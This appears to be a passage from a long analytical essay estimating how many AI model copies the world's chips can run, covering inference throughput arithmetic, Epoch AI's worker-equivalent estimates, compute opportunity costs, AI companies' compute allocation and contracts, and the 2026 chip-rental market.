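Forethought concedes that a lack of data could delay the automation of AI research and would slow later progress. When AI systems invent a new technique, the next model will have no textbooks or forum posts to learn it from. Companies may also refuse to share their data. But Forethought expects that AI would learn most of the work in competitive industries within about a year of the burst of progress in AI research.

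Both sides agree that a system trained for AI research would need data from other jobs before it could do them, but they disagree about how much data it would need and how long that data would take to collect. Forethought seems right that learning methods transfer well, but its examples come mostly from fields with either abundant data or a clear score, such as Go, where a game has a winner within hours. A better learning method would reduce the number of claims the insurer's model has to learn from, but it would still take three years to find out whether a settlement led to a lawsuit. Reed also describes current models better, since Forethought's reply depends on a method that future systems would have to invent.

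### Learning from many copies at once

Fine-tuning ends at some point, while people keep learning as they work. Continual learning would let a model also make lasting improvements from everyday use. In *What fully automated firms will look like*, Patel combines this with copying. He imagines a central AI executive that sends out specialized copies of itself and reabsorbs what they learn from every customer conversation and engineering decision. The copies would share what they learned through written summaries, direct exchange of the models' internal representations, and precise changes to the weights.

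Patel expects this to be more efficient than averaging the copies' weights, and simple arithmetic shows why it would need to be. Suppose 1,000 copies start with weights *W* and each learns something different, so that copy *i* ends up with *W* + Δ*ᵢ*. Their average is

*W* + (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ₁₀₀₀) ÷ 1,000.

Averaging the changes made by a thousand copies preserves a change in full if every copy has made it, but shrinks it to a thousandth of its size if only one has. Google has used a form of averaging to improve word suggestions on phone keyboards, where the phones are all learning much the same task. Averaging would work badly when only one agent has discovered how a particular supplier commits fraud. Adding up the changes would keep each at full size, but conflicting changes could then interfere with each other.

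A developer can also collect the copies' records and train one model on all of them, together or in turn. Xi and colleagues' experiments suggest that a model can learn several jobs in turn. An agent trained on shopping and then on crafting scored 82.5 on crafting, slightly more than one trained only on crafting, and its shopping score fell only from 86.5 to 86.3. Agents trained on all five settings in turn did about as well as agents trained on a mixture of them, although they forgot more of the search and household tasks. But each stage was a separate training run with a reliable grader. An agent at work may get no grade, or may draw the wrong lesson from an unusual case.

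Rank-1 adapters might make such updates small enough to apply while a model is in use. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2025) explored this in *Write small, learn forever*, based on work at Baseten, a company that runs models for its customers. They began by saying they were no longer sure adapters were the right way to think about continual learning. Epoch AI's board-game tests also suggest that continual learning is still an open problem.

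Even if merging worked perfectly, many customers would object to it. Forethought notes that AI companies currently win business customers by promising never to train on their data. An insurer that has trained its copies to spot a new kind of fraud would not want a competitor's copies to gain the same skill. Forethought expects exclusive deals, in which a company's data trains a model that works only for that company. All of the insurer's copies would then share what they learned, but they would no longer be interchangeable with other companies' copies.

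## How many copies the available chips can run

Once a developer has trained a model for a job, the number of copies it can run depends on its chips and on how much compute each copy needs. The compute per copy varies widely with how much text is in the copy's context, how fast it has to answer and how many other copies share its chips. A rack of 72 chips that can run more than 11,000 copies with short contexts at a comfortable speed may run only about 300 with long ones. Sotala's formula divides total compute by the compute per copy, as if every copy needed the same amount.

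### Reading the context and writing the answer

An instance first processes its whole context at once to fill its KV cache (prefill), then generates its answer one token at a time (decoding).

At both stages the chips have to do arithmetic, and they also have to move numbers from memory to the circuits that do it. They can do both at once, so a stage takes roughly as long as the slower of the two:

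time = max(arithmetic time, data-movement time).

In May 2026, Epoch AI applied this rule to a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips running Kimi K2.6. At best, the rack can do 7.2 × 10¹⁷ operations per second and move 576 TB per second out of its memory. Kimi K2.6 uses only 32 billion of its trillion weights for any one token, with one multiplication and one addition for each. Reading 8,000 tokens therefore takes

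2 × 32 billion × 8,000 = 5.1 × 10¹⁴ operations,

or about 0.7 milliseconds. The model also has to compare the tokens with one another, which brings the total to about 1 millisecond per session. Moving the weights takes 500 GB ÷ 576 TB per second, or 0.87 milliseconds, but the rack does this only once for the whole batch. With 100 sessions in the batch, the arithmetic takes about 100 milliseconds and the data movement about one. Reading is therefore limited by how fast the chips can calculate.

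In the writing stage, the rack must move the weights again for every token, along with each session's KV cache, but it does only one token's worth of arithmetic per session. If the same 100 sessions each write 1,000 tokens, moving the data takes about 920 milliseconds and the arithmetic takes no more than 50. Memory speed therefore limits how fast the rack can write, and the arithmetic circuits are idle most of the time.

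### Adding sessions to a batch

For requests with 8,000 tokens of context and a 1,000-token answer, Epoch AI put the arithmetic for both stages at 1.5 milliseconds per session. Data movement takes 869 milliseconds for the weights, which all the sessions share, plus 0.5 milliseconds per session. The rack can do the arithmetic of reading for some sessions while it moves data to write for others, so a batch of *B* sessions takes

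max(1.5*B*, 869 + 0.5*B*) milliseconds.

The two terms are equal when *B* is 869, which is where the figure of about 870 sessions comes from.

| Sessions in the batch | Time for 1,000 tokens each | Total output per second | Output per session per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.92 seconds | 109,000 tokens | 1,090 tokens |
| 870 | 1.3 seconds | 667,000 tokens | 770 tokens |
| 5,000 | 7.5 seconds | 667,000 tokens | 130 tokens |

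Going from 100 sessions to 870 raises the rack's output sixfold and slows each session by only about 30 percent. Beyond 870, adding sessions divides the same output into smaller shares. The exact threshold is uncertain even in theory, because Epoch AI's calculation gives the arithmetic for writing as 0.5 milliseconds per session in one place and 0.3 in another. The lower figure would move the threshold to about 1,090 sessions.

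Longer contexts lower the crossover, which is the number of sessions at which the rack reaches its maximum output. The model compares each token with all the earlier ones, so a context of 8,000 tokens contains about 32 million pairs and one of 25,000 tokens about 312 million. Arithmetic grows faster than data movement as the context gets longer, so at 25,000 tokens the crossover is about 130 sessions.

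Operators can also use the idle circuits to make a model write faster. In speculative decoding, a small model guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass. Each correct guess saves one pass through the large model's weights. Epoch AI estimated that this triples the speed of writing for a given batch. It doesn't speed up reading, so total output rises by a factor of only 1.6 to 2.

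All these figures assume perfect hardware. To correct them, Epoch AI fitted its model to 111 test runs that SemiAnalysis had collected for Kimi K2.5, which has the same basic design. Before the correction, the model had overestimated the test results by a factor of five on average, though by less at high output. In the best fit, chips reached 65 percent of their advertised arithmetic speed and 30 percent of their advertised data speed, with a delay of 5 milliseconds per token. This lowered Epoch AI's estimate for the rack, including speculative decoding, to 400,000 output tokens per second. That figure is an extrapolation, because the busiest tests ran on much smaller systems than a full rack.

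### How many sessions fit in memory

The rack has 13.4 TB of fast memory. The weights take up 0.5 TB, which leaves 12.9 TB for KV caches. A session with 8,000 tokens of context needs 280 MB, so

12.9 TB ÷ 280 MB ≈ 46,000 sessions

would fit. At 128,000 tokens, each session needs 16 times as much, or about 4.5 GB, and only 2,900 would fit.

The 46,000 sessions could not all run at a usable speed, because sharing 400,000 tokens per second would give each fewer than nine. The table uses Epoch AI's assumption that users want at least 35 tokens per second, which is close to what several commercial services deliver. The table's rack outputs for longer contexts are the 400,000 scaled in proportion to Epoch AI's world totals.

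| Context | KV cache per session | Sessions that fit in a rack | Output per rack per second | Sessions at 35 tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 280 MB | 46,000 | 400,000 tokens | 11,400 |
| 25,000 tokens | 875 MB | 14,700 | 120,000 tokens | 3,400 |
| 128,000 tokens | 4.5 GB | 2,900 | 10,000 tokens | 290 |

By the end of 2025, Nvidia had sold about 48,000 racks' worth of its GB200 and GB300 Blackwell chips, which made up roughly 40 percent of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI estimated that these chips could produce 20 billion output tokens per second from a model like Kimi K2.6 at 8,000 tokens of context, 6 billion at 25,000, and 500 million at 128,000. At 35 tokens per second per session, that is enough for about 570 million sessions at the shortest context length or 14 million at the longest, so the same chips running the same model can support 40 times as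 many AI workers when contexts are short.

The long-context figures are probably too low for agents. Epoch AI assumed that every request starts from scratch, so the rack reads 128,000 tokens for every 1,000 it writes. An agent usually continues the same session, and if its KV cache is still in memory, the rack only has to read the new tokens. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026), a study of coding agents, found that 90 to 94 percent of the tokens the agents processed were cached context.

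If the rack never had to reread anything, it could run roughly 800 long sessions instead of 290, even before any gain from speculative decoding. At 35 tokens per second, it has 28.6 milliseconds per token, of which 5 are delay. In the remaining 23.6 milliseconds, at 30 percent of its advertised data speed, it can move about 4.1 TB, which is enough for the weights and about 800 caches of 4.5 GB, one per session.

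While an agent waits for a test to finish or a customer to reply, its cache can take up memory that another agent could use. An operator can delete the caches of waiting agents to make room, but their contexts then have to be read again later.

For this reason, newer estimates for agents start from memory. In an October 2026 estimate in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, Jason Li calculated that the memory shipped through 2027 could run 33 million to 171 million agents at once if they use frontier models (the most capable available), or billions if they use efficient open models. The totals for the end of 2025 are already out of date, since Epoch AI reports that capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year.

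### Converting tokens into workers

An instance that runs continuously at 35 tokens per second writes about 3 million tokens a day. Estimating how many human workers that replaces requires an assumption about how many tokens equal a day of human work.

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated how many "digital workers" OpenAI could deploy on tasks its models could already do. The median estimate was 7 million, with a 90 percent interval from 400,000 to around 300 million.

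Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.1 million Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip, and used 44 percent of them, or about 480,000, for inference. Allowing for the low efficiency of real inference, these could do about 10²⁵ operations a day. GPT-5, OpenAI's main model at the time, probably needed between 100 billion and 600 billion operations per token, which implies very roughly 10 trillion to 100 trillion tokens a day.

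Epoch AI also estimated daily tokens from usage. ChatGPT sent about 4 billion messages a day, which at 4,000 tokens each makes 16 trillion tokens. Epoch AI added a quarter more for companies that use the model through their own software. The total of 20 trillion is well within the range estimated from the chips. Combining the two methods gave a median of 19 trillion tokens a day.

Epoch AI then converted tokens to workers in two ways. People think at around 380 words per minute, so someone who thinks for eight hours gets through

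380 × 60 × 8 ≈ 182,000 words,

or about 240,000 tokens. Dividing 19 trillion by 240,000 gives about 80 million workers. But this assumes that a token from GPT-5 is worth as much as a token of human thought.

The other conversion used tasks from METR, which measures the length of the tasks AI systems can complete by how long they take people. On a software task that takes a person an hour, GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens. An eight-hour day of such tasks would take 800,000 to 8 million tokens, so 19 trillion tokens correspond to between 2.4 million and 24 million workers. This method seems better because it counts completed work instead of words, though models do unusually well at software. The median of 7 million combines both conversions.

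By these measures, the instance that writes 3 million tokens a day does the work of 12 or 13 people if tokens are equivalent to human thoughts, or 0.4 to 4 people if the METR tasks are typical. Because one copy isn't equivalent to one worker, "seven million workers" doesn't mean seven million running copies.

OpenAI also has more chips than Epoch AI assumed. Epoch AI has since used OpenAI's published figures for its data centres' electric power to estimate that the company has the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s. With everything else unchanged, this would raise the estimate from 7 million workers to about 11 million, which is a small change given that the upper end of the estimate is 750 times the lower end.

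### Estimates based on the training run

Dario Amodei's claim that a developer could run millions of copies of a model on the computers that trained it rests on a simpler method. Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, applied this method to GPT-4. He assumed that training took 3 × 10²⁵ operations over 115 days, or about 3 × 10¹⁸ per second, and that the model needed 10¹² operations per token. The same computers could then produce 3 million tokens per second, enough for 300,000 copies at 10 tokens per second each.

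The number of copies depends heavily on the choice of 10 tokens per second. People read at about 238 words per minute, or 5.3 tokens per second, and type at about 52 words per minute, or 1.2 tokens per second. The same computers could run about 570,000 copies at reading speed, or about 2.6 million at typing speed. If the model needed ten times as many tokens as a person to do the same work, both of these copy counts would fall by a factor of ten.

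This method also counts only arithmetic, but generating text is limited by data movement. It therefore tends to overestimate how many copies the chips can run, especially when the copies have long contexts.

### Many slow copies or a few fast ones

An operator can also choose how fast each copy runs. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) estimates the number and speed of copies for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research within a few years. Dean expected the leading company to be running about a million copies at 50 times human thinking speed by the end of 2027, using 6 percent of its compute.

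Dean took human thinking speed to be 10 words per second, so each of the million copies would produce 500 words, or about 670 tokens, per second. Dean's detailed table lists only 600,000 copies at 430 tokens per second in the last quarter of 2027. That comes to 258 million tokens per second, less than 40 percent of the roughly 670 million implied by the headline figures.

Over a day, the 600,000 copies would write about 22 trillion tokens, close to the 19 trillion that Epoch AI estimated for OpenAI in 2025. So 600,000 copies and 7 million workers represent similar amounts of text, and the counts differ because Dean counted fast copies while Epoch AI counted human working days. The quality of the text would be very different, since Dean was describing superintelligent systems. The forecast assumes that AI researchers will have shrunk the best model from 10 trillion weights to 2 trillion while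 making it far more capable. Without that assumption, the same chips would run far fewer copies, or slower ones.

To show the trade-off between the number of copies and their speed, Dean imagined 1,000 large inference chips that might exist in 2027, running a model with 10 trillion weights. Each chip has 17.8 TB of memory and can move 720 TB per second. The weights take up 5 TB, and 11 TB is available for KV caches, enough for 440 sessions averaging 20,000 tokens each. Generating one token for every session requires moving the weights and all the caches, about 16 TB in total, so each session can produce 45 tokens per second.

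The company could instead spread each copy of the weights over ten chips and run only ten sessions on it. Together, the ten chips can move 7,200 TB per second, and each step requires moving only about 5.3 TB, so each session runs at about 1,350 tokens per second.

| Arrangement of 1,000 chips | Copies | Tokens per second for each copy | Total tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 440 sessions on each chip | 440,000 | 45 | 19.8 million |
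| 10 sessions on every ten chips | 1,000 | 1,350 | 1.35 million |

The fast copies are 30 times as quick, but the chips can run only 1/440 as many of them, so total output falls by a factor of about 15. With only ten sessions in a batch, the chips move 5 TB of weights to write ten tokens. The extra speed is worth the lost output when each step of a job depends on the one before, as in a long proof. For a million separate insurance claims, the slow copies are much better because total output matters more than the speed of each copy.

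Dean's numbers also depend on the model's design. They imply a 25 GB KV cache for a 20,000-token session, while Kimi K2.6 would need only 0.7 GB for the same text because it compresses its cache. Storing the cache more compactly can therefore let the same chips run many more copies, which is one reason estimates for frontier models and efficient open models differ so much.

### Longer reasoning and the price of a task

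Many models now generate long reasoning before they answer, which may improve their work but leaves less chip time for other tasks. At 400,000 tokens per second, a rack generates 1.44 billion tokens an hour, enough for 1.44 million answers of 1,000 tokens or 14,400 tasks of 100,000 tokens each. The true number of long tasks would be lower because the reasoning also makes the context longer.

Prices show how this trade has developed. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) calculated what it cost to run whole benchmarks between April 2024 and November 2025. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used by the price per token at the time, then used regression to estimate how the cost of a given score had changed. Among the models that offered the best value, that cost fell by a factor of 5.3 per year for difficult science questions and 11.7 for competition mathematics.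 They estimated a factor of 4.7 for software repairs, but had so few data points that the cost may not have fallen at all.

Over the same period, the cost of running whichever model held the record rose by a factor of 3 to 18 per year, as later record-holders were larger and reasoned for longer. If the price of inference falls tenfold but a slightly better score takes a hundred times as much inference, the total cost still rises tenfold. The range is rough because only five to seven models per benchmark had held the record.

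A firm with a fixed budget could therefore run five to ten times as many copies each year if it accepted last year's quality. If it always used the best model, the number would fall each year to between a third and an eighteenth of the previous year's. Part of the progress on benchmarks came from higher spending. When Gundlach and colleagues held cost constant, yearly improvement on the science questions was about half as fast, though the difference was much smaller for mathematics and software.

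More recent estimates differ on how quickly AI labour is getting cheaper. Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given level of performance on five benchmarks had fallen about 13-fold per year since 2023. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found that the list price per token, adjusted for model capability, fell by only about 40 percent per year between January 2025 and July 2026.

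Epoch AI looked for the cheapest way to reach a fixed score, while Zhu estimated how prices had changed across the whole market. Zhu found that existing models hardly got cheaper. The savings came from new models that could do more for a similar price, so only customers who switched models benefited. A firm like the insurer, whose adapter works on only one base model, would have to pay to retrain it before switching.

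Zhu could not establish whether the price per completed task had fallen, because the token counts came from a single set of measurements in the summer of 2026 and could not show whether a model had started to use more or fewer tokens. The main estimate for March to July 2026 was consistent with anything from an annual fall of 77 percent to an annual rise of 86 percent. Zhu withdrew a per-task result reported in an earlier version of the paper. The counts also covered only 14 of the 87 models behind Epoch AI's result, so they don't contradict it.

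At any one time, some AI agents cost far more to run than others. *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026) compared agents on data analysis tasks, using list prices from October 2026. GPT-6 Astra cost $8.46 per task, while GLM, a Chinese open model, cost at most 5.5 cents. A budget of $1,000 would pay for 118 tasks with Astra or about 18,000 with GLM. Dividing each task among several agents multiplied the cost by 1.7 to 4, depending on how the models tended to work.

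Whether the cheap worker is a bargain depends on how often it succeeds. If a program can check each answer, the owner can simply try again after a failure, and

average cost per success = cost per attempt ÷ success rate.

One task in *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* was to fix a fault in a software library for astronomers. With the original description of the fault, the agent succeeded 47 percent of the time at its lowest reasoning setting and 99 percent at the higher ones. The low setting would need 2.1 attempts per success on average, so it would be cheaper if an attempt at the high setting costs more than about 2.1 times as much. If a person has to check every attempt, the high setting may be cheaper anyway. A more structured description was an alternative to longer reasoning. Across ten such descriptions of the same fault, the agents fixed it 99.6 percent of the time.

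## Moving compute from one use to another

A company that wants to run twice as many copies of an AI system needs chips for them, and those chips are usually already in use. It can divert chips from serving customers, running research experiments or training its next model, or it can rent more if any are available. How easily it can add copies therefore depends on what it has to give up to run them.

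### What an extra copy displaces

The opportunity cost of using a resource is the value of its best alternative use. In April 2026, an hour on one of Nvidia's newest Blackwell chips rented for $4.08, according to The Decoder's *The AI industry is running out of compute*. An owner who uses a rack of 72 such chips therefore gives up about $294 an hour in rent, even if the rack is fully paid for.

For an AI company, the opportunity cost of compute can be higher than the rent. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic had revenue of $16.29 billion and spent $2.38 billion on serving customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Each dollar spent thus brought in about $6.84. If Anthropic had moved a dollar's worth of compute from its customers to an internal project, it might have lost that much in sales. But the loss could have been much smaller,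 because many customers who ran into usage limits were subscribers, who pay the same monthly fee however much they use.

The economist Pascual Restrepo bases a theory of wages on opportunity cost in *We Won't Be Missed* (2025). He assumes that compute can do all economically valuable work and that the supply of compute keeps growing. A person's wage then approaches

wage = compute needed to do the same work × value of that compute in its best other use.

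Suppose an AI bookkeeper works as fast as a human one and uses half a Blackwell chip. At $4.08 per chip-hour, the human bookkeeper would earn $2.04 an hour, because that is what her employer would otherwise spend on compute. Her wage would double if the chip's rental price doubled, but it wouldn't depend on how long she had trained or how much the firm needed its books done. In Restrepo's model, people may keep some kinds of work, but the share of total income that goes to wages falls towards zero as compute grows.

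Wages do not work this way in 2026, when models still fail at most of the real jobs researchers have given them. But where a model can do a job, an employer already faces Restrepo's choice between a person and a chip, and a shortage of chips makes hiring the person comparatively cheaper.

### How AI companies divide their compute

OpenAI used about half of its compute in 2025 for inference and half for research and training, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Research and training had a larger share in 2024, and most of that went to experiments rather than the final training of released models. So a company that needs chips to run more copies of a model can postpone some experiments and still finish its next model. But even if OpenAI had stopped all research and training at the end of 2025, it could only have doubled its inference.

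Anthropic uses an even larger share for research and training. Tom's Hardware based the following estimates on the prospectus Anthropic published in October 2026, before selling shares to the public.

| Use of compute | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Paying customers, at most | $1.02 billion (44%) | $2.38 billion (27%) |
| Free users, at most | $0.12 billion (5%) | $0.64 billion (7%) |
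| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion (51%) | $5.93 billion (66%) |
| Total | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |

By these figures, Anthropic could have roughly tripled the compute available to its users by moving all its other compute to them. Some of the compute in the last category already runs copies of Claude for Anthropic's staff, so the total number of copies would have risen by less.

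Anthropic wrote in the prospectus that customers consistently wanted more compute than it had. It still gave two thirds of its compute to other purposes, presumably because it expected better models to be worth more than the sales it missed. It describes its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" but does not disclose how it divides that compute among them.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five developers with the most compute (OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI) probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Meta uses much of its computing power to choose the posts and advertisements that people see on Instagram. In mid-2025, outside estimates put the split between this work and Meta's most advanced AI models at about 50–50. Meta has since made those models a higher priority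 and could move still more chips to them, but it relies on advertising revenue to pay for the chips.

### OpenAI's closure of Sora

In spring 2026, OpenAI announced that it would close Sora, an app that made videos from written descriptions. One reason was to free compute for coding and business products built on a new model codenamed Spud. The app and website were to close on 26 April, and the service that let other companies' software use Sora was to follow in September. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, told the Wall Street Journal that a lack of compute was forcing the company to make hard choices about which projects to shelve, according to The Decoder.

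The Decoder's account doesn't include how much compute Sora was using or how soon the coding products got it. The technical switch was probably quick, since operators can replace one model's weights with another's in minutes. The commercial side took longer because OpenAI promised developers about five more months of access than app users got, and some chips had to keep generating videos for as long as it kept that promise.

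Even a large transfer of compute would soon have been used up. Developers' use of OpenAI's models rose from 6 billion tokens per minute in October 2025 to 15 billion by the end of March. Suppose Sora had used a fifth of OpenAI's inference compute, which is only a guess for illustration. Closing it would have given the other products 25 percent more compute. If their needs were growing as fast as developers' token use, they would have needed all of the extra compute within about six weeks.

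OpenAI's closure of Sora is good evidence that a company can move chips between very different kinds of work, in this case from video to programming. It is weaker evidence about what a company will give up to free chips, because freeing compute was only part of the reason for the closure and OpenAI might not have closed a more successful product.

### The shortage of 2026

Other companies were also short of chips that spring. Anthropic's Claude was available to customers' software 98.95 percent of the time in the 90 days to 8 April, according to The Decoder. That amounts to almost 23 hours of outages. Established cloud companies usually manage 99.99 percent, which would allow only 13 minutes over the same period. David Hsu, who runs the software company Retool, preferred Anthropic's model but switched to OpenAI's because Anthropic's kept going down.

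Companies also began to ration compute. GitHub put new limits on its coding assistant on 10 April, and users who reached them had to wait or choose another model. OpenAI started charging businesses for its coding agent per token instead of per message. Anthropic tightened its session limits in late March and temporarily doubled the allowance at quiet times of day, which encouraged customers to use chips that might otherwise have been idle.

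In April, Anthropic announced an agreement with Amazon that would deliver a meaningful amount of compute within three months and almost a gigawatt by the end of the year. A month later, it got capacity faster by renting all of Colossus 1, a data centre owned by Elon Musk's SpaceX, which also owns the rival AI developer xAI. The site had more than 220,000 chips, and Anthropic planned to use them mainly to relax its limits on paying customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design*. Because SpaceX had to give up the chips, the deal didn't increase the world's total capacity.

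A Blackwell chip rented for $4.08 per hour in April, 48 percent more than two months earlier. The rent for the B200, a common Blackwell chip, peaked at $6.11 on 30 May and fell to $4.22 by 21 June, according to finanzen.at's *Sinkende GPU-Spotpreise werfen Fragen zur Bewertung der NVIDIA-Aktie auf* (2026). Customers had been cutting back. Uber, for instance, had spent its whole 2026 AI budget by April and then capped spending at $1,500 per employee per month.

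By October, rents had rebounded to 120 percent above their January level for the B200 and 160 percent above it for the older H200, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. Even the six-year-old A100 cost more to rent than at the start of the year.

### Contracts for compute

Anthropic buys most of its compute 12 to 18 months in advance, so the number of copies it can run this year depends largely on forecasts it made last year. It can rent more at short notice, but usually at a higher price. Its largest contracts run for years, according to Tom's Hardware's list from the October prospectus.

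| Supplier | Amount | Term | Can Anthropic leave? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | About $161.2 billion | Five-year leases | Only after a default |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | On 90 days' notice, once initial periods end in January and March 2027 |
| Google | At least $114.5 billion | To July 2033 | Only if Google breaks the contract |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion | To April 2036 | Only if Amazon breaks the contract |
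| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | To May 2033 | Only if Microsoft breaks the contract or fails to deliver |

Sean (2026) reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* that an amended filing a week later raised the minimum for Google to $121.3 billion.

According to Mint's *Explained*, if Anthropic has used only $90 billion worth of Amazon's services by April 2036, it must still pay the other $20 billion of its minimum. Anthropic's customers have made no such promises, and Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that they can leave at any time.

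Estimates of Anthropic's total computing commitments vary widely because the contracts' terms differ so much. Reuters put the total at at least $518 billion over a decade, about 80 percent of it payable whether or not Anthropic uses the capacity, while MarketWatch put it at up to $807 billion. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* explains that Reuters used an earlier, confidential prospectus and that MarketWatch combined firm commitments with spending that might never happen.

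These contracts make it hard to turn money into compute quickly, and even harder to turn compute back into money. They also change the opportunity cost of running another copy. When compute is scarce, each extra copy displaces a paying customer. But if demand fell and Anthropic still had to pay for capacity it could not resell, it could run extra copies on that capacity at almost no further cost. It might then use AI for jobs that were not worth the compute a few months earlier.

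### Falling rents in November 2026

In November there were some signs that the shortage was easing. An executive at a company that sells inference said that multi-year rents for some of Nvidia's best chips had dropped 30 to 40 percent in a few weeks, according to a report in The Information cited by the Taiwanese news site NOWnews. The hourly rent for a B200 fell 8.8 percent between 8 and 24 November. At an event in San Francisco's young market for chip leases, 59 percent of participants wanted to sell and 23 percent wanted to buy. Some of the sellers were AI companies trying to resell capacity they had rented.

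SpaceX also cut its asking price for a Blackwell chip in a small cluster from $15–$15.50 an hour to $10–$12, according to SemiAnalysis. SemiAnalysis reported that Anthropic was giving up a cluster of about 50,000 H200s that it rented from SpaceX, but Chinese news sites differ on how certain this is. IT之家's *降幅约 20%~35%：报告称马斯克 SpaceX 降价出租 AI 算力* says Anthropic "may" not renew the lease, while 钛媒体's *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell芯片租金最高约35%* says it will not. SpaceX was already offering those chips to others from early 2027 for about $5 an hour, roughly 23 percent below the market price.

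IT之家 also reports that Anthropic executives told analysts the SpaceX agreement would not extend beyond the second quarter of 2027. Musk replied that Anthropic would very probably keep renting and that it wanted another 10 gigawatts. Both sides may have been negotiating in public.

The H200 lease is weak evidence that Anthropic needs less compute. An H200 does arithmetic about as fast as an H100, so the cluster equals roughly 4 percent of the 1.19 million H100 equivalents that Epoch AI estimates Anthropic was using at the end of 2025. It is a smaller share of what Anthropic uses now. At $5 an hour each, 50,000 chips would cost about $180 million a month, while Anthropic's full payments to SpaceX come to about $3.1 billion. A company that expects newer chips soon might well return its old ones even if it is still short of capacity.

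The fall in multi-year rents is better evidence because it reflects what buyers expect over several years. But most of this market consists of private contracts, so published prices cover only a small part of it. Rents had also dropped by almost a third in June before rising to new highs, and by late November they had recovered slightly from the later fall. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, still thought the world had far too little computing infrastructure, though his company would benefit if others built more.

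### Why one chip cannot always replace another

Using chips for one task has an opportunity cost only if they could do something else. Their range of other uses depends on their design, their software, how they are connected, where they are and who may use them.

Google's first AI chip, in use from 2015, could run models but not train them. It calculated with small whole numbers, which are precise enough to run a finished model but usually too coarse for the tiny adjustments made in training. Most of today's large AI chips can do both, though not equally well. Writing text requires fast memory, while training and reading require fast arithmetic, so a designer who spends more of the budget on memory makes the chip less suitable for training and reading, and vice versa.

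Software ties many chip users to one chipmaker. Engineers write the most heavily used parts of a model's software for a particular kind of chip, and code tuned for Nvidia's chips will not run on Google's without a good deal of rewriting. Anthropic uses chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, and has built software that assigns work among them. According to its prospectus, this software took "years of significant investment to build" (quoted in Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). The investment made Anthropic's compute more fungible, but a smaller company could not easily match it.

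Connections between chips matter most in training. The chips usually split each step of the work and have to combine their results before any of them can start the next. If 200,000 chips need one second for their share and 20,000 older chips need two, all 220,000 take two seconds unless engineers give the older ones less to do. In inference, each rack can run its own copy of the weights, so a slow rack delays only its own users. Tom's Hardware suggests this is a key reason SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to a competitor. The site contains several types of chip, which made it a poor place to train xAI's models but a good one for answering requests from Claude's customers.

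Chips also depend on the building around them. According to Epoch AI, one campus in Indiana held Amazon Trainium2 chips equivalent to around 500,000 H100s at the end of 2025, about two fifths of Anthropic's estimated total. Nobody can move a campus like that to where electricity is available. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said in November 2025 that his company had chips it couldn't plug in because it lacked buildings with enough power.

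Export rules can stop one customer from using a chip that others can still use. In November 2026, new American rules stopped Chinese AI companies from using advanced chips through data centres in Southeast Asia. The Information expected the rules to increase the American supply of chips as suppliers redirected chips from Asia, according to Michael Parekh's *AI: SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine* (2026).

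In a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Nadella argued that companies should plan for flexibility from the start by building a "fungible fleet" of data centres in many places that can train models, generate data or serve customers, with chips from several generations. He warned that one discovery about how to build models could make a data centre designed around the previous method obsolete. He also wanted to buy chips gradually, so Microsoft would not be stuck with a huge stock of one generation.

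The case against a fungible fleet is cost, since a company that knows it will run one model for five years can save money with chips and connections that suit that model. Nadella's advice also fits Microsoft's business, because a cloud company has to serve customers who want different things. But the events of 2026 mostly support him. SpaceX found a tenant for a site that was badly suited to training, and owners of six-year-old chips could charge more than in January. Part of this was luck, because owners can rent out almost any chip in a shortage. If rents keep falling, owners of less flexible chips will probably lose their tenants first.

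### Growth of capacity and demand

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the world's inference capacity was growing 3.4-fold per year while demand for tokens was growing about tenfold. In November, its *Data Insights* reported that capacity for running agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, but computing capacity had grown only 2.6-fold.

These capacity figures differ partly because they measure different things. The 2.6 is the yearly growth in how many simple calculations the chips can do. Agents depend more on memory size and speed, which have improved faster than arithmetic, and better software also gets more work out of the same chips. Dividing 4.6 by 2.6 suggests that a given amount of computing capacity could do almost 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier. The 3.4 comes from long-run hardware trends. Epoch AI applied these trends to a single model, Kimi K2.6, at fixed context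 lengths, and found that arithmetic would eventually become the bottleneck because it was growing 3.4-fold per year while memory speed was growing 4.1-fold.

Growth estimates also depend on the period measured. Epoch AI estimates that total computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold per year since 2022, a period that includes a surge in sales in 2023. Since 2024, the computing power of newly sold chips has grown about 2.5-fold per year. After such a surge, growth in total capacity slows only gradually. Suppose the world has 5 units of capacity and buys 10, 25 and 62.5 more over the next three years. Sales grow 2.5-fold each year, but total capacity rises from 5 to 15, 40 and then 102.5, growing 3.0-fold, 2.7-fold and 2.6-fold.

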